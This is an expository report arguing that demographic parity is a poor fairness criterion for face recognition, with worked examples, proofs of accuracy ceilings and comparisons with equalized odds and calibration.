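# Why demographic parity is a poor fairness criterion for face recognition

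## How face recognition works and what fairness between groups can mean

Face recognition identifies a person, or checks who they claim to be, from an image of their face. People use it to unlock phones, border gates use it to compare travellers with their passport photographs, and police use it to search collections of mugshots. Its error rates often differ by sex, age and ancestry. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, tested 189 algorithms for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and found such differences in most of them.

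Judging whether a system is fair between groups requires choosing what should be equal across them. The groups are defined by a sensitive attribute, such as sex, race, ethnicity or age. One popular criterion in machine learning is demographic parity, also called statistical parity or independence, which requires a system to produce each output at the same rate for every group. A lender would approve the same share of applicants from every group, and a face recognition system would declare matches at the same rate for every group. Whether that is desirable in face recognition depends on what a match is.

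### From image to decision

Kotwal and Marcel (2025), in *Review of Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition*, describe how face recognition usually works. Software finds the face in each of two images and aligns it to a standard position. A feature extractor, usually a deep neural network, turns each aligned face into an embedding (also called a template or descriptor), a list of numbers that summarizes the face. The system then compares the two embeddings, commonly by the angle or distance between them, to compute a similarity score. If the score reaches a chosen threshold, the system declares a match.

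Developers train the extractor on photographs labelled by identity, but the finished algorithm is not specific to any particular person. Grother and colleagues explain that it extracts identity-related information from photos of people who were usually not in the training data. The algorithm recognises someone only by comparing one embedding with another.

Scores from different algorithms have no common unit. In the lecture slides *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) lists the scores that several algorithms give two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. An algorithm from 2024 returns 6803.72 and one from 2025 returns 0.4118, and each score is a strong match on its own algorithm's scale. A score therefore has no meaning until somebody sets a threshold, which Grother describes as the system owner's way of implementing a policy.

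Face recognition systems are used for verification and identification. Verification is a one-to-one comparison, such as checking whether the person at a gate matches the photo in the passport. Identification is one-to-many. The system compares one face image with a gallery of enrolled people and returns either every candidate above a similarity threshold or a fixed number of the most similar ones. A casino that checks visitors against a list of banned gamblers uses a threshold. Investigators often set the threshold to zero, so a search always returns a fixed number of candidates, such as 50, even when the person is not in the gallery. A human reviewer then has to decide whether any of them match.

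Identification now works very well on decent photographs. Grother added his own 2004 portrait to a gallery of 12 million other people and searched for it with ten algorithms, using photos from other years. A 2014 photo with his head turned 90 degrees was among those that returned the portrait as the top match with a high score. He says a search with a recent leading algorithm succeeds every time if the person is in the gallery, the enrolled photo is not too old, and the image is unmanipulated and of reasonable quality. He adds caveats for twins, occlusion, attacks and demographics, but a recognizer that never errs is no longer purely theoretical.

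Both jobs differ from classifying a face by sex or estimating its age. A classifier's correct output is a trait of the person in one image, while in recognition the correct output is whether two images show the same person. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* page lists identity and face analysis, which includes age estimation, under separate headings. People regularly confuse the two. Grother and colleagues complained that much of the debate about bias in face recognition cited two studies of gender classifiers, neither of which had evaluated a recognition algorithm. Nobody proposes making a sex classifier fair by requiring its output to be independent of sex, because it would then be useless. The conflict between independence and accuracy is less obvious in recognition, because the correct output is not a person's sex or race.

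### Two kinds of error

Two images of the same person form a mated pair, and images of two different people form a non-mated pair. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of non-mated pairs that the system wrongly declares a match. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of mated pairs that it wrongly declares to be different people. The true match rate is one minus the FNMR.

Here are invented scores for twelve pairs. Both faces in each pair belong to the same group, as in the non-mated pairs on NIST's current demographics page, *FRTE Demographics*.

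| | Mated pairs | Non-mated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.92, 0.84, 0.76, 0.58 | 0.53, 0.21 |
| Group B | 0.88, 0.79 | 0.71, 0.55, 0.34, 0.17 |

Across all twelve pairs, a threshold of 0.50 recognizes all six mated pairs but also accepts three of the six non-mated ones, so the FNMR is 0 and the FMR is 50%. At 0.60, the system makes one error of each kind, so both rates are one in six. At 0.80, it accepts no non-mated pairs but misses three of the six mated ones, so the FMR is 0 and the FNMR is 50%. Raising the threshold never raises the FMR or lowers the FNMR. A better algorithm reduces the overlap between mated and non-mated scores, while the threshold only sets the cutoff within that overlap.

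Real systems use far stricter settings than an example with twelve pairs can show. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, a March 2026 trade-press report, gives an FNMR of 0.0108, or about one missed mated pair in 93, at an FMR of one in a million for an algorithm a little above the middle of NIST's table.

The consequences of each error depend on the use. On a phone, a false non-match makes the owner try again, while a false match lets a stranger in. Grother and colleagues point out that in a search for passport fraud, a false match can lead to a false accusation or deportation, while a false non-match benefits the fraudster.

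The base rate, which is the share of cases in a group whose true answer is positive, also matters. In verification, it is the share of pairs that are mated, which is 4 in 6 for group A above and 2 in 6 for group B. The algorithm doesn't affect the base rate, which depends on who turns up and what the operator compares them with. It can be extreme, as Grother and colleagues note that at some access points impostors almost never try to get in, so nearly every comparison there is mated.

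### Four criteria on the same scores

Y is 1 for a mated pair and 0 for a non-mated one. D is 1 when the system declares a match and 0 when it does not, and G is the group. P means probability, and the bar inside the brackets means "given". The next table shows the outcome counts for each group at the three thresholds.

| Group A / group B | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.60 | Threshold 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
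| Pairs declared a match | 5 of 6 / 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 / 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 / 1 of 6 |
| FMR | 1 of 2 / 2 of 4 | 0 of 2 / 1 of 4 | 0 of 2 / 0 of 4 |
| FNMR | 0 of 4 / 0 of 2 | 1 of 4 / 0 of 2 | 2 of 4 / 1 of 2 |
| Correct answers | 5 of 6 / 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 / 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 / 5 of 6 |
| Declared matches that are right | 4 of 5 / 2 of 4 | 3 of 3 / 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 / 1 of 1 |
| Declared non-matches that are right | 1 of 1 / 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 / 3 of 3 | 2 of 4 / 4 of 5 |

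Demographic parity is a condition on the first row alone:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

Demographic parity holds at a threshold of 0.60, where the system declares three matches in each group. The formula doesn't include the true answer Y, so anyone can check parity by counting outputs. In a mortgage example from *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026), a bank preselects 30% of the applicants in each group, which satisfies parity regardless of who later repays. But groups with equal counts can have different errors. In the same column, Group A's three matches are all correct and the system missed a fourth, while one of Group B's three matches pairs two different people. De Freitas Pereira and Marcel (2020) warn in *Fairness in Biometrics* that a classifier might equalize the totals by trading false positives for false negatives within a group.

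Equalized odds, or separation, makes the same comparison separately for each true answer. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, require that

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and for y = 1

This equalizes the FMR when y = 0 and the true match rate, hence the FNMR, when y = 1. For yes-or-no decisions, the criterion is therefore the same as error-rate balance. It holds at 0.50 and 0.80 but fails at 0.60, the only setting where demographic parity holds. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only the y = 1 condition.

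Accuracy parity asks for the same overall share of right answers:

P(D = Y | G = A) = P(D = Y | G = B)

*FairSSL* (2025), a paper on self-supervised learning, lists equal accuracy alongside the other two criteria. In the example, accuracy is 0.60 in both groups, with five right answers in each. Like parity, equal accuracy does not measure which kind of mistake each group suffers.

Calibration turns the conditioning round. It starts from the system's output and asks how often that output is right:

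P(Y = 1 | D = d, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = d, G = B), for d = 0 and for d = 1

De Freitas Pereira and Marcel define sufficiency the same way, but with the similarity score in place of the decision D. The criterion is not met at any of the three thresholds. At 0.80, every declared match is correct in both groups, but declared non-matches are correct only 50% of the time in group A and 80% of the time in group B.

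Forensic experts use a related idea when they report a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the two images showed the same person than if they showed different people. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) found that converting scores to ratios in the same way for everyone produced ratios that were too high for Indian and Black faces and too low for White ones. The ratios differed across groups by a factor of roughly 6 to 15 on one set of real faces, depending on the recognizer, and by only about 1.6 to 2.3 on another. In court, an inflated ratio overstates the evidence against an Indian or Black suspect.

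Suppose the recognizer makes no errors, so that D = Y for every pair. Equalized odds, accuracy parity and calibration then all hold, because both error rates are zero in both groups. Of the four criteria, only demographic parity might fail.

### Why parity comes up for faces at all

De Freitas Pereira and Marcel surveyed work on differences between groups in biometrics, the recognition of people by bodily traits such as faces and fingerprints. They wrote that the papers used different criteria but that the trend seemed to be towards statistical parity, even where the papers didn't state this. This was their impression, and they gave no counts to support it. They define a system as fair if all groups have the same FMR and FNMR at a given threshold, which they identify as equalized odds.

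Some of the drift probably comes from loose vocabulary. Godbole, Grosz and colleagues (2022) say in a footnote to *On Demographic Bias in Fingerprint Recognition* that by fairness they mean the absence of demographic bias "or existence of demographic parity". A page later they reject statistical parity as unsuitable for biometric recognition. They argue that if a man tries to pass as a female user of a face recognition system, it would be unreasonable to expect the outcome to be independent of his gender. They add that the field usually works with equalized odds. In papers like this one, "parity" seems to mean equality of whatever is being measured, which is harmless until a reader takes the word in its technical sense.

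Other papers define demographic parity properly. *The Impact of Balancing Real and Synthetic Data on Accuracy and Fairness* (Atzori, Cosseddu and colleagues, 2024) names parity, equalized odds and sufficiency as the field's three key concepts of demographic fairness. It describes parity as the requirement that a person's demographic attributes not affect the system's outcome, but then measures the spread of verification accuracy between ethnic groups, which is closer to accuracy parity. *Fairness Index Measures to Evaluate Bias in Biometric Recognition* (2023) also includes a definition related to demographic parity in its account of fairness for biometrics, then analyses the distribution of scores in each group.

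Some researchers pursue independence more directly, by training networks to produce embeddings that carry less information about race or sex. Kotwal and Marcel describe one such system, DebFace, which uses adversarial training to separate identity features from gender, age and race.

NIST does not use demographic parity in its official testing, but compares groups by FMR and FNMR at a fixed threshold. According to *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), the international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10:2024 also calls for measuring differences in those two rates and prescribes no single fairness score. The objection to demographic parity therefore applies to papers that list it as a goal for face recognition, and to methods designed to achieve independence without regard to whether a correct system would have it, but not to how the main testing bodies work.

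The objection is only that a perfect recognizer need not satisfy demographic parity. On the twelve pairs above, an errorless system would declare a match for four of group A's six pairs and two of group B's, so parity would fail. A perfect recognizer does satisfy parity when the base rates are equal. The benchmark on which Atzori and colleagues assess fairness contains 6,000 mated and 6,000 non-mated pairs for each of four ethnic groups, so an errorless system would declare a match for exactly half the pairs in every group. Parity would hold there because the benchmark's builders made the base rates equal, which nobody does for the queue at a border.

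## Why demographic parity can rule out a perfect predictor

The errorless recognizer failed parity on the twelve pairs because four of group A's six pairs were mated and only two of group B's were. Nothing about that depends on faces. The same argument works for any predictor:

1. A perfect predictor's output is always the true answer, so D = Y.
2. The true answer is positive more often in one group than in the other, so P(Y = 1 | G = A) ≠ P(Y = 1 | G = B).
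3. Putting D in place of Y gives P(D = 1 | G = A) ≠ P(D = 1 | G = B), so parity fails.

Hardt and colleagues made this argument about loans. If default rates differ between groups, a lender bound by demographic parity cannot use a predictor that is right about every borrower, even though such a predictor "can hardly be considered discriminatory as it represents the actual outcome". A perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds, the criterion they proposed instead.

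The algebra is correct, but it shows only that demographic parity and perfect prediction conflict. Faulting parity for that conflict requires the further premise that nothing is wrong with the true labels differing between groups. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, accordingly limits the objection to cases where the true label's dependence on the attribute is "unobjectionable". The best defence of parity is that this condition fails for some labels.

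Demographic parity is also a problem for imperfect predictors, which include every predictor of loan defaults. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) studies how to combine yes-or-no labels from many fallible annotators. It measures violations by the parity gap, the difference between the groups' rates of positive outputs. Under certain conditions on the annotators' skill, the combined labels' parity gap approaches that of the true labels as the number of annotators grows. If the rates of positive true labels differ by 20 percentage points between groups, adding annotators brings the combined labels' gap closer to 20 points.

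### How much error parity forces

Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that if a predictor satisfies demographic parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates.

For group A, p_A is the base rate, r_A is the share of positive outputs and e_A is the error rate; p_B, r_B and e_B are the same quantities for group B. The proof uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For a yes-or-no variable, this is the difference between the two probabilities of "yes", so the distance between truth and output in group A is |p_A − r_A|.

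This distance cannot exceed the group's error rate:

|p_A − r_A| ≤ e_A

A false positive adds one to the number of positive outputs, and a false negative subtracts one. Changing the total by twenty therefore takes at least twenty errors, and more if some cancel out.

The triangle inequality comes next. The direct distance from p_A to p_B is never longer than a detour through r_A and r_B:

|p_A − p_B| ≤ |p_A − r_A| + |r_A − r_B| + |r_B − p_B|

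Under parity r_A equals r_B, so the middle term is zero. Replacing the two outer terms with the error rates, which are at least as large, gives the result:

e_A + e_B ≥ |p_A − p_B|

Suppose 30% of group A and 10% of group B qualify for a loan, and a lender selects the same share of both groups. The two groups' error rates then add up to at least 20%, so at least one group has an error rate of 10% or more. The next table gives the lowest possible error rates in this case. The last column assumes that group A makes up 80% of the population.

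| Share selected in each group | Error rate, group A | Error rate, group B | Sum | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 10% | 40% | 26% |
| 10% | 20% | 0% | 20% | 16% |
| 20% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| 30% | 0% | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| 40% | 10% | 30% | 40% | 14% |

Any share between 10% and 30% can reach the bound, and shares outside that range do worse. A perfect predictor would select 30% of group A and 10% of group B and make no errors.

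If the lender may leave a small parity gap, the middle term stays in, and the bound becomes

e_A + e_B ≥ |p_A − p_B| − |r_A − r_B|

A tolerance of 5 points lowers the bound from 20% to 15%. The bound reaches zero only at a tolerance of 20 points, the perfect predictor's gap. If everyone in one group qualifies and nobody in the other does, the bound under exact parity is 100%. A lender who approves everybody reaches this bound by being wrong about every member of the second group.

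The bound holds for every method of prediction, but it matters less for predictors that already make many mistakes. Zhao and Gordon trained a neural network on 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The base rates were 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women. With no attempt at fairness, the error rates for men and women summed to 27.5%, and the parity gap was 18.9 points. They then trained a second network to predict gender from the first one's internal features, and penalized the first network whenever the second predicted correctly. One penalty setting cut the gap to 3.2 points and raised the summed error only to 29.5%. A penalty ten times as heavy cut the gap to 2.8 points but raised the summed error to 36.0%.

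The first network got close to parity with two extra points of summed error because it was already making many mistakes, and some of them could change from one kind to the other. A perfect predictor has no mistakes to change, so with the same base rates, its summed error would have to rise from zero to at least 16.5% to bring its gap down to 3.2 points. Moving toward parity therefore adds more error to a good predictor than to a bad one.

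Hardt and colleagues estimated how much profit a lender would lose under demographic parity, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and four racial groups. In their model, a loan is profitable if the applicant's chance of avoiding default is above 82%. Demographic parity kept 69.8% of the highest possible profit, while equal opportunity, which equalizes approval rates among people who would repay, kept 92.8%. With no fairness constraint, black applicants who would have repaid were much less likely to qualify than others who would have repaid. Under demographic parity, they were more likely to qualify.

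### Which group gets the errors

Ordinary training determines how the two groups share the errors, which the lower bound leaves open. It minimizes the overall error rate, which in the table is lowest when the lender selects 30% of each group. All the errors are then in group B. Lowering the shared selection rate by one point would add one point of error in group A, which has 80% of the people, and remove one point in group B, which has 20%.

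Lei, Gohari and Farnia (2024) proved in *On the Inductive Biases of Demographic Parity-based Fair Learning Algorithms* that the most accurate predictor under exact parity gives every group the majority group's distribution of labels, provided that one group makes up more than half of the data and that the features and the sensitive attribute together determine the label. The result still holds approximately when parity is slightly violated. If the majority's share is 1/2 + δ and the violation, summed over groups and outputs, is at most ε, the distribution of each group's outputs is within a total variation distance of (1/2 + 1/(4δ))ε from the majority's distribution of labels. For an 80% majority, this bound is about 1.33ε.

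They also measured the effect on COMPAS, a dataset about American criminal defendants. They took a sample that was 80% non-white and trained a network to predict reoffending within two years. Without a fairness penalty, it predicted no reoffending for 46.0% of non-white and 74.7% of white defendants. With a penalty on violations of parity, the rate for non-white defendants hardly changed, at 46.3%, while the rate for white defendants, the minority in this sample, fell by almost 26 points to 49.0%. Overall accuracy fell only from 68.0% to 66.8%, so anyone who looked only at accuracy and the parity gap would have considered the penalty a success.

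White defendants were the minority in that sample, so the shift went against them. The theorem depends on which group is larger, not on which is disadvantaged.

In one of their experiments, classifiers predicted the gender of celebrities from photographs. The sensitive attribute was blond hair, which 80% of the sample had. An ordinary classifier labelled 57.3% of the people without blond hair as women. A classifier trained for parity labelled 98.8% of them as women, because its rate for this minority had moved towards its rate for the blond majority. The result shows how requiring independence from an attribute can affect a system that works on faces, although the experiment tested gender classification rather than recognition.

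As a remedy, Lei and colleagues proposed training the predictor against the least favourable mix of the groups within some distance of the real one. On the COMPAS sample, this brought the two rates together at about 62%, roughly midway between their starting values, with an accuracy of 66.0%. The minority's rate no longer makes nearly all of the adjustment, but Zhao and Gordon's bound still applies. When features don't fully determine the label, the theoretical result needs further assumptions. Lei and colleagues could not check these assumptions on these datasets, although the shifts went in the predicted direction.

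### Meeting parity badly

The table assumed that the lender makes the fewest errors that parity allows. Parity doesn't require this. Let t be the share of qualified people whom a system accepts and f the share of unqualified people whom it accepts. For a group with base rate p, the rate of positive outputs is

P(D = 1) = p × t + (1 − p) × f

Parity constrains only this total, and very different combinations of t and f can produce the same one.

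The easiest way to satisfy parity is to ignore the applicants and approve everybody, reject everybody or toss a coin. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) showed how a fairness rule can push a lender towards this. Their main principle is that people who are similar for the purpose at hand should get similar treatment. In their example, a lender shows a better loan offer to people with good credit and a worse one to people with poor credit, and nearly all members of a minority have poor credit. Parity requires the lender to show the better offer to the minority as often as to everyone else. But similar treatment then entitles people with poor credit in the majority to the same chance of seeing it, so everybody has the same odds whatever their credit. Constant outputs satisfy equalized odds too, so parity is not the only criterion that a lender can meet by ignoring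 the applicants.

De Freitas Pereira and Marcel warned that a system can also trade false positives for false negatives within a group. If 30 of group A's 100 people qualify, a lender who approves 20 of those 30 and 10 of the other 70 makes 20 mistakes but has the same approval rate as a lender who makes none.

Worse, a system can satisfy demographic parity while choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. Suppose the lender approves the 30 qualified people in group A but draws 30 names at random from the 100 people in group B, of whom 10 qualify. On average, it approves 3 qualified people and 27 unqualified people in group B. Parity holds exactly, but the error rate is zero in group A and 34% in group B. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) calls this the criterion's "laziness". The lender would fail equalized odds, because it approves every qualified person in group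 A but only 30% of those in group B.

Dwork and colleagues describe a malicious version, in which an organisation deliberately picks unqualified members of a group so that their failures seem to justify discrimination later. They also mention a milder version in hiring, where auditors check that a firm interviews enough minority candidates but the firm takes less care to invite the best ones. Ignorance can have the same effect. For example, if a minority's most talented students go into engineering while the majority's go into finance, a recruiter who looks for economists in both groups will pick the wrong people from the minority, even while selecting from both groups at equal rates. According to Hardt and colleagues, the pattern can also arise naturally when a system has little training data from one group.

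### Combining parity with other criteria

Requiring equalized odds as well as parity would stop the careless lender, but the two are rarely compatible. Under equalized odds, t and f are the same in both groups. Subtracting group B's rate of positive outputs from group A's leaves

P(D = 1 | G = A) − P(D = 1 | G = B) = (p_A − p_B) × (t − f)

Parity requires the left side to be zero. Either the base rates are equal, or t equals f, which makes the system useless because it accepts qualified and unqualified people at the same rate. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) credits this result to Barocas and colleagues, and Shah proves it in a few lines of lecture slides.

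The equation also gives the size of the violation. With base rates of 30% and 10%, a system that accepts 90% of qualified and 10% of unqualified people in each group has a parity gap of 16 points. If it improves to 99% and 1%, the gap grows to 19.6 points. Reducing the error rates while keeping them equal across the groups therefore widens the parity gap.

When base rates differ, demographic parity conflicts with calibration even for a useless predictor. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider systems that give each person a probability. If a system is calibrated in each group, then 70% of the people in a group who score 0.7 are truly positive, and the same holds for every other score. The average score in each group must therefore equal the group's base rate. Parity for scores requires these averages to be equal,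 so the base rates must be equal too. Giving everyone the same score satisfies parity, but if base rates differ, that score is miscalibrated for at least one group. Mitchell and colleagues report a corresponding result by Barocas and colleagues for sufficiency.

These conflicts arise only when base rates differ, in which case equalized odds and calibration also conflict with each other for any imperfect predictor. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that parity is a central goal in some settings and a legal requirement in others. But they consider it "often neither feasible nor desirable" in their own examples, which include medical tests for conditions that are more common in some groups than others.

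### When the recorded answer is itself unjust

Defenders of parity start from the fact that a predictor is perfect only relative to a label. Courts in the United States use risk tools to help decide whom to release before trial, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that the data behind these tools often records new arrests, because nobody can observe crime directly. Suppose that 20 of every 100 people released in each of two groups commit another crime, but police arrest 15 of them in one group and 5 in the other. A perfect predictor of arrest would flag 15 people in the first group and 5 in the second, so parity would rightly rule it out. A perfect predictor of crime would flag 20 in each group and satisfy parity.

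Equalized odds and calibration don't correct for a faulty label, because both compare the output with that label. Hardt and colleagues admit that their criterion, equalized odds, needs a reliable target and that the measurement of the target may be biased.

Several papers formalise this defence. *Group Fairness by Probabilistic Modeling with Latent Fair Decisions* (2020) treats the recorded labels as biased versions of hidden fair labels that satisfy parity. Its method predicted the fair labels with high accuracy on synthetic data, where they were known. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) assumes that the best possible classifiers would accept the same share of both groups, and studies data in which bias has affected the disadvantaged group. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) includes a proof in which imposing parity on the biased data recovers the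 best classifier for the original data, but the proof also assumes that this classifier satisfies parity.

These models don't refute the perfect-predictor argument, because they only assume that its second step is false for the label that matters. If that assumption is true, a perfect predictor of the real target would satisfy parity. But if the real rates of reoffending in the example were 25% and 15%, imposing parity would replace one distortion with another.

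Another version of the defence accepts that the label is accurate but objects to how the conditions it records came about. Mitchell and colleagues call this societal bias, as distinct from errors in sampling and measurement. Even a flawless record of crime would reflect, among other things, how legislators chose to define it. Dwork and colleagues describe a similar idea behind affirmative action, that current measures of merit miss the potential of people who lacked the resources to develop it. Someone who holds this view may accept that exam results differ between groups and still want equal university admission rates. They are treating parity as a policy for distributing a benefit, so the claim that it makes predictions less accurate is true but somewhat less relevant.

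This version works best when everyone would want the same decision whatever the truth about them, as with university admission or release from jail. It works less well for loans, since borrowers who can't repay may damage their credit records.

Statistics alone can't show whether a label deserves this treatment; one also has to know how the labels came about. Hardt and colleagues constructed two imaginary cases in which the label, the group and the best available score have exactly the same joint distribution. In one, the score uses race or a proxy for it, such as the language someone speaks at home. In the other, it uses only wealth, which differs by race and directly affects repayment. No test on those three quantities can distinguish the cases, although most people would judge them differently. Similarly, a 20-point difference in base rates looks the same in a table whether it comes from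 biased policing or from real differences in behaviour.

The defence therefore applies only if the label is a proxy that misrepresents what it stands for more in one group than in another, or if it accurately records a disadvantage that the decision would prolong. There must also be reason to think that the groups' rates would be about equal if the measurement error or the disadvantage were corrected.

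In face recognition, the label records whether two photographs show the same person. That is the fact the system is meant to determine, not a proxy for something else. The label also does not record a disadvantage that an unjust society has imposed. It can be wrong, as when a clerk files a photograph under the wrong name, and such mistakes may even be more common for one group. But the remedy is to correct the file, and there is no reason to expect every group to have the same share of mated pairs (two photographs of the same person) after the correction.

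Injustice can affect whose photographs are on file and what happens after a match. If police arrest members of one group too readily, more of them end up in the mugshot collection, and an accurate search will find more of them. That is a serious reason to object to the arrests and the use of the collection. Imposing demographic parity on the matching software in response would make it miss people who are in the collection, or match people who are not.

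## What demographic parity demands when the target is a person's identity

The correct answer in face recognition concerns who is in the picture, but its form differs between identification and verification. *Towards Fair Face Verification* (Sarridis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2023) defines identification as a function that returns a person and verification as a function that returns 1 or 0. Demographic parity restricts the output, so it requires something different in each task. The derivations below are original to this report and follow from the definitions, except for results and data credited to named works.

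### Identification

Suppose every enrolled person has one fixed value of the sensitive attribute, so the attribute is a function of identity. Let I be the person in the photograph, Î the person the system names, and g(i) the group of person i. The group of the person in the photograph is then G = g(I).

*What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* gives a general form of demographic parity, which requires the output to be independent of the attribute, however many values the output can take. A system that returns names must therefore return each name equally often for every group. For example, it must return "Anna" as often for photographs of men as for photographs of women. A perfect recognizer violates this requirement because it returns "Anna" only for photographs of Anna, who is a woman.

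Suppose a gallery contains two women, Anna and Beth, and two men, Carl and David, and people search for all four equally often. The table shows three systems. Where it lists two names, the system picks one of them at random with equal probability.

| Person in the photograph | Perfect recognizer | "Women only" system | "Coin" system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Anna | Anna | Anna or Carl |
| Beth | Beth | Beth | Beth or David |
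| Carl | Carl | Anna | Carl or Anna |
| David | David | Beth | David or Beth |
| Correct answers | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Demographic parity | fails | holds | holds |

The "women only" system returns Anna and Beth half the time each, for both women and men. The "coin" system returns each of the four names a quarter of the time for both sexes. Both systems satisfy parity exactly. No system that satisfies parity on this gallery can be right more than half the time.

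To see why, note that naming the right person always means naming someone from the right group. The system therefore cannot be right about the person more often than it is right about the group:

P(Î = I) ≤ P(g(Î) = G)

Under parity the name is independent of the group, so the probability on the right splits into a sum over groups a:

P(g(Î) = G) = Σ P(g(Î) = a) × P(G = a)

This is a weighted average of the groups' shares, and an average can't exceed the largest value in it. (If the system sometimes returns nobody, the weights add up to less than one and the sum is smaller still.) Hence

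P(Î = I) ≤ the share of the largest group

The ceiling is 50% when searches are split equally between two groups and 25% when they are split equally among four. The groups' shares of searches need not equal their shares of the gallery, and the gallery's size doesn't affect the ceiling. With as many searches for women as for men, the ceiling is 50% whether the gallery holds four people or 12 million, as did the one Grother searched for his own portrait.

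Both systems that reach the ceiling are odd. The "women only" system identifies every woman correctly and gives every man a woman's name. The "coin" system treats the sexes alike, but it has to identify everyone correctly and then, in half of all searches, name someone of the other sex instead. At the ceiling the two sides of the first inequality are equal, so a system that gets the group right also gets the person right, and all its mistakes are between groups. Real recognizers tend to confuse people within the same group instead. De Freitas Pereira and Marcel cite several studies in which false matches were substantially rarer between people from different groups than between people from the same group. To reach parity, such a recognizer would have to add mistakes between groups, which it seldom makes otherwise and which a human reviewer would often notice at once.

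If one group is larger, the maximum overall accuracy under parity is higher, but reaching it requires misidentifying everyone in the smaller group. When 80% of searches are for members of group A, a system can be right 80% of the time under parity, but only by giving every member of group B the name of somebody in group A. This is an extreme case of the pattern that Lei and colleagues proved for parity-based training, in which every group receives the majority's distribution of labels.

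Dividing people into more groups lowers the ceiling on accuracy. Two sexes and four ethnic groups give eight combinations, and if these are equally common the ceiling is 12.5%. Sarridis and colleagues cross four ethnic groups with two sexes and six age ranges, which gives 48 subgroups and would put the ceiling at about 2%. Smaller subgroups usually make a fairness audit more informative, because they can reveal people for whom the system works badly, but under parity they only reduce the accuracy that anyone can have. If each group contained one person, a system could do no better than to return the same name every time.

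The derivation doesn't require the attribute to be visible in a face, and the ceiling on accuracy doesn't depend on any claim about the biology of sex or race. Whether someone's passport number is odd or even is also a function of identity. If odd and even numbers were equally common, a recognizer that satisfied parity between their holders could be right at most half the time.

Approximate parity helps very little. Suppose women and men are equally common, and let the gap be how much more often the system returns a woman's name for women than for men. A system that always returns a name gets the group right in (1 + gap)/2 of searches, so its accuracy can't be higher than that. With a gap of 5 percentage points, accuracy is at most 52.5%. A recognizer that is right in 99% of searches must have a gap of at least 98 points.

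The ceiling is a special case of a published theorem. *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing* (2022) gives the lowest possible error under parity for any number of groups and labels, when the input fully determines the label. Under exact parity, finding this error means finding a single distribution of outputs that is as close as possible, on average, to the true label distributions of all the groups. In identification, these distributions have no names in common, so they are as far apart as possible. Zhao and Gordon had already given a lower bound on error for two groups and yes-or-no labels.

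The definition of demographic parity that Atzori and colleagues give applies to a system's outcome, and the outcome of an identification is a name. Researchers who list parity as a goal for face recognition probably don't have names in mind. One could instead apply the criterion to a cruder output, whether the search returns anybody at all. If everyone searched for is in the gallery, a perfect recognizer passes because it always returns somebody, but so does a system that always returns the wrong person.

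### Equalized odds once identity is given

Equalized odds usually avoids parity's conflict with accuracy by comparing groups only among cases with the same true answer. In identification the true answer is the person, so the condition becomes

P(Î = j | I = i, G = A) = P(Î = j | I = i, G = B), for all people i and j

Let person i be Anna, group A women and group B men. The left side is the chance that a search for Anna returns person j. The right side is the same chance for searches in which Anna is a man, and there are none. The same thing happens for everyone else in the gallery, because fixing the person also fixes the group. The condition therefore never has two groups to compare, so every system passes, including the perfect recognizer, the "women only" system, and a system that recognizes every woman and calls every man Anna.

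When applied directly to names, demographic parity rules out every accurate recognizer, while every recognizer satisfies equalized odds. To compare groups usefully, an evaluator has to pool the people in each group or change what counts as the true answer.

Accuracy parity pools the people in each group, and it makes sense for names as well as for yes-or-no answers. On the four-person gallery, the "women only" system fails, with an error rate of 0% for women and 100% for men. The perfect recognizer passes, but so does the "coin" system, with a 50% error rate for each sex, so anyone who uses accuracy parity also has to look at the error rate itself.

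Sarridis and colleagues made this type of comparison by using each photograph in a test set to search the whole set. They scored the rankings by mean average precision, which is high when other photographs of the same person appear near the top. The network ranked women's photographs less well, scoring 0.725 for women and 0.767 for men, a difference that equalized odds conditioned on identity could not have detected.

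The alternative is to make pairs of photographs the unit of comparison. *Distill and De-bias* (Dhar, Gleason and colleagues, 2021) applies equalized odds this way, taking all pairs in which both faces have the same attribute value, such as two women or two men, and asking whether the two photographs show the same person. Women and men each have mated and non-mated pairs, so one can compare the true match rate and the false match rate (FMR) between them. This comparison is meaningful even though the paper calls gender and race "integral to the face identity", because the true answer for a pair is only "same" or "different", and knowing that two photographs show the same person reveals nothing about whether that person is a woman.

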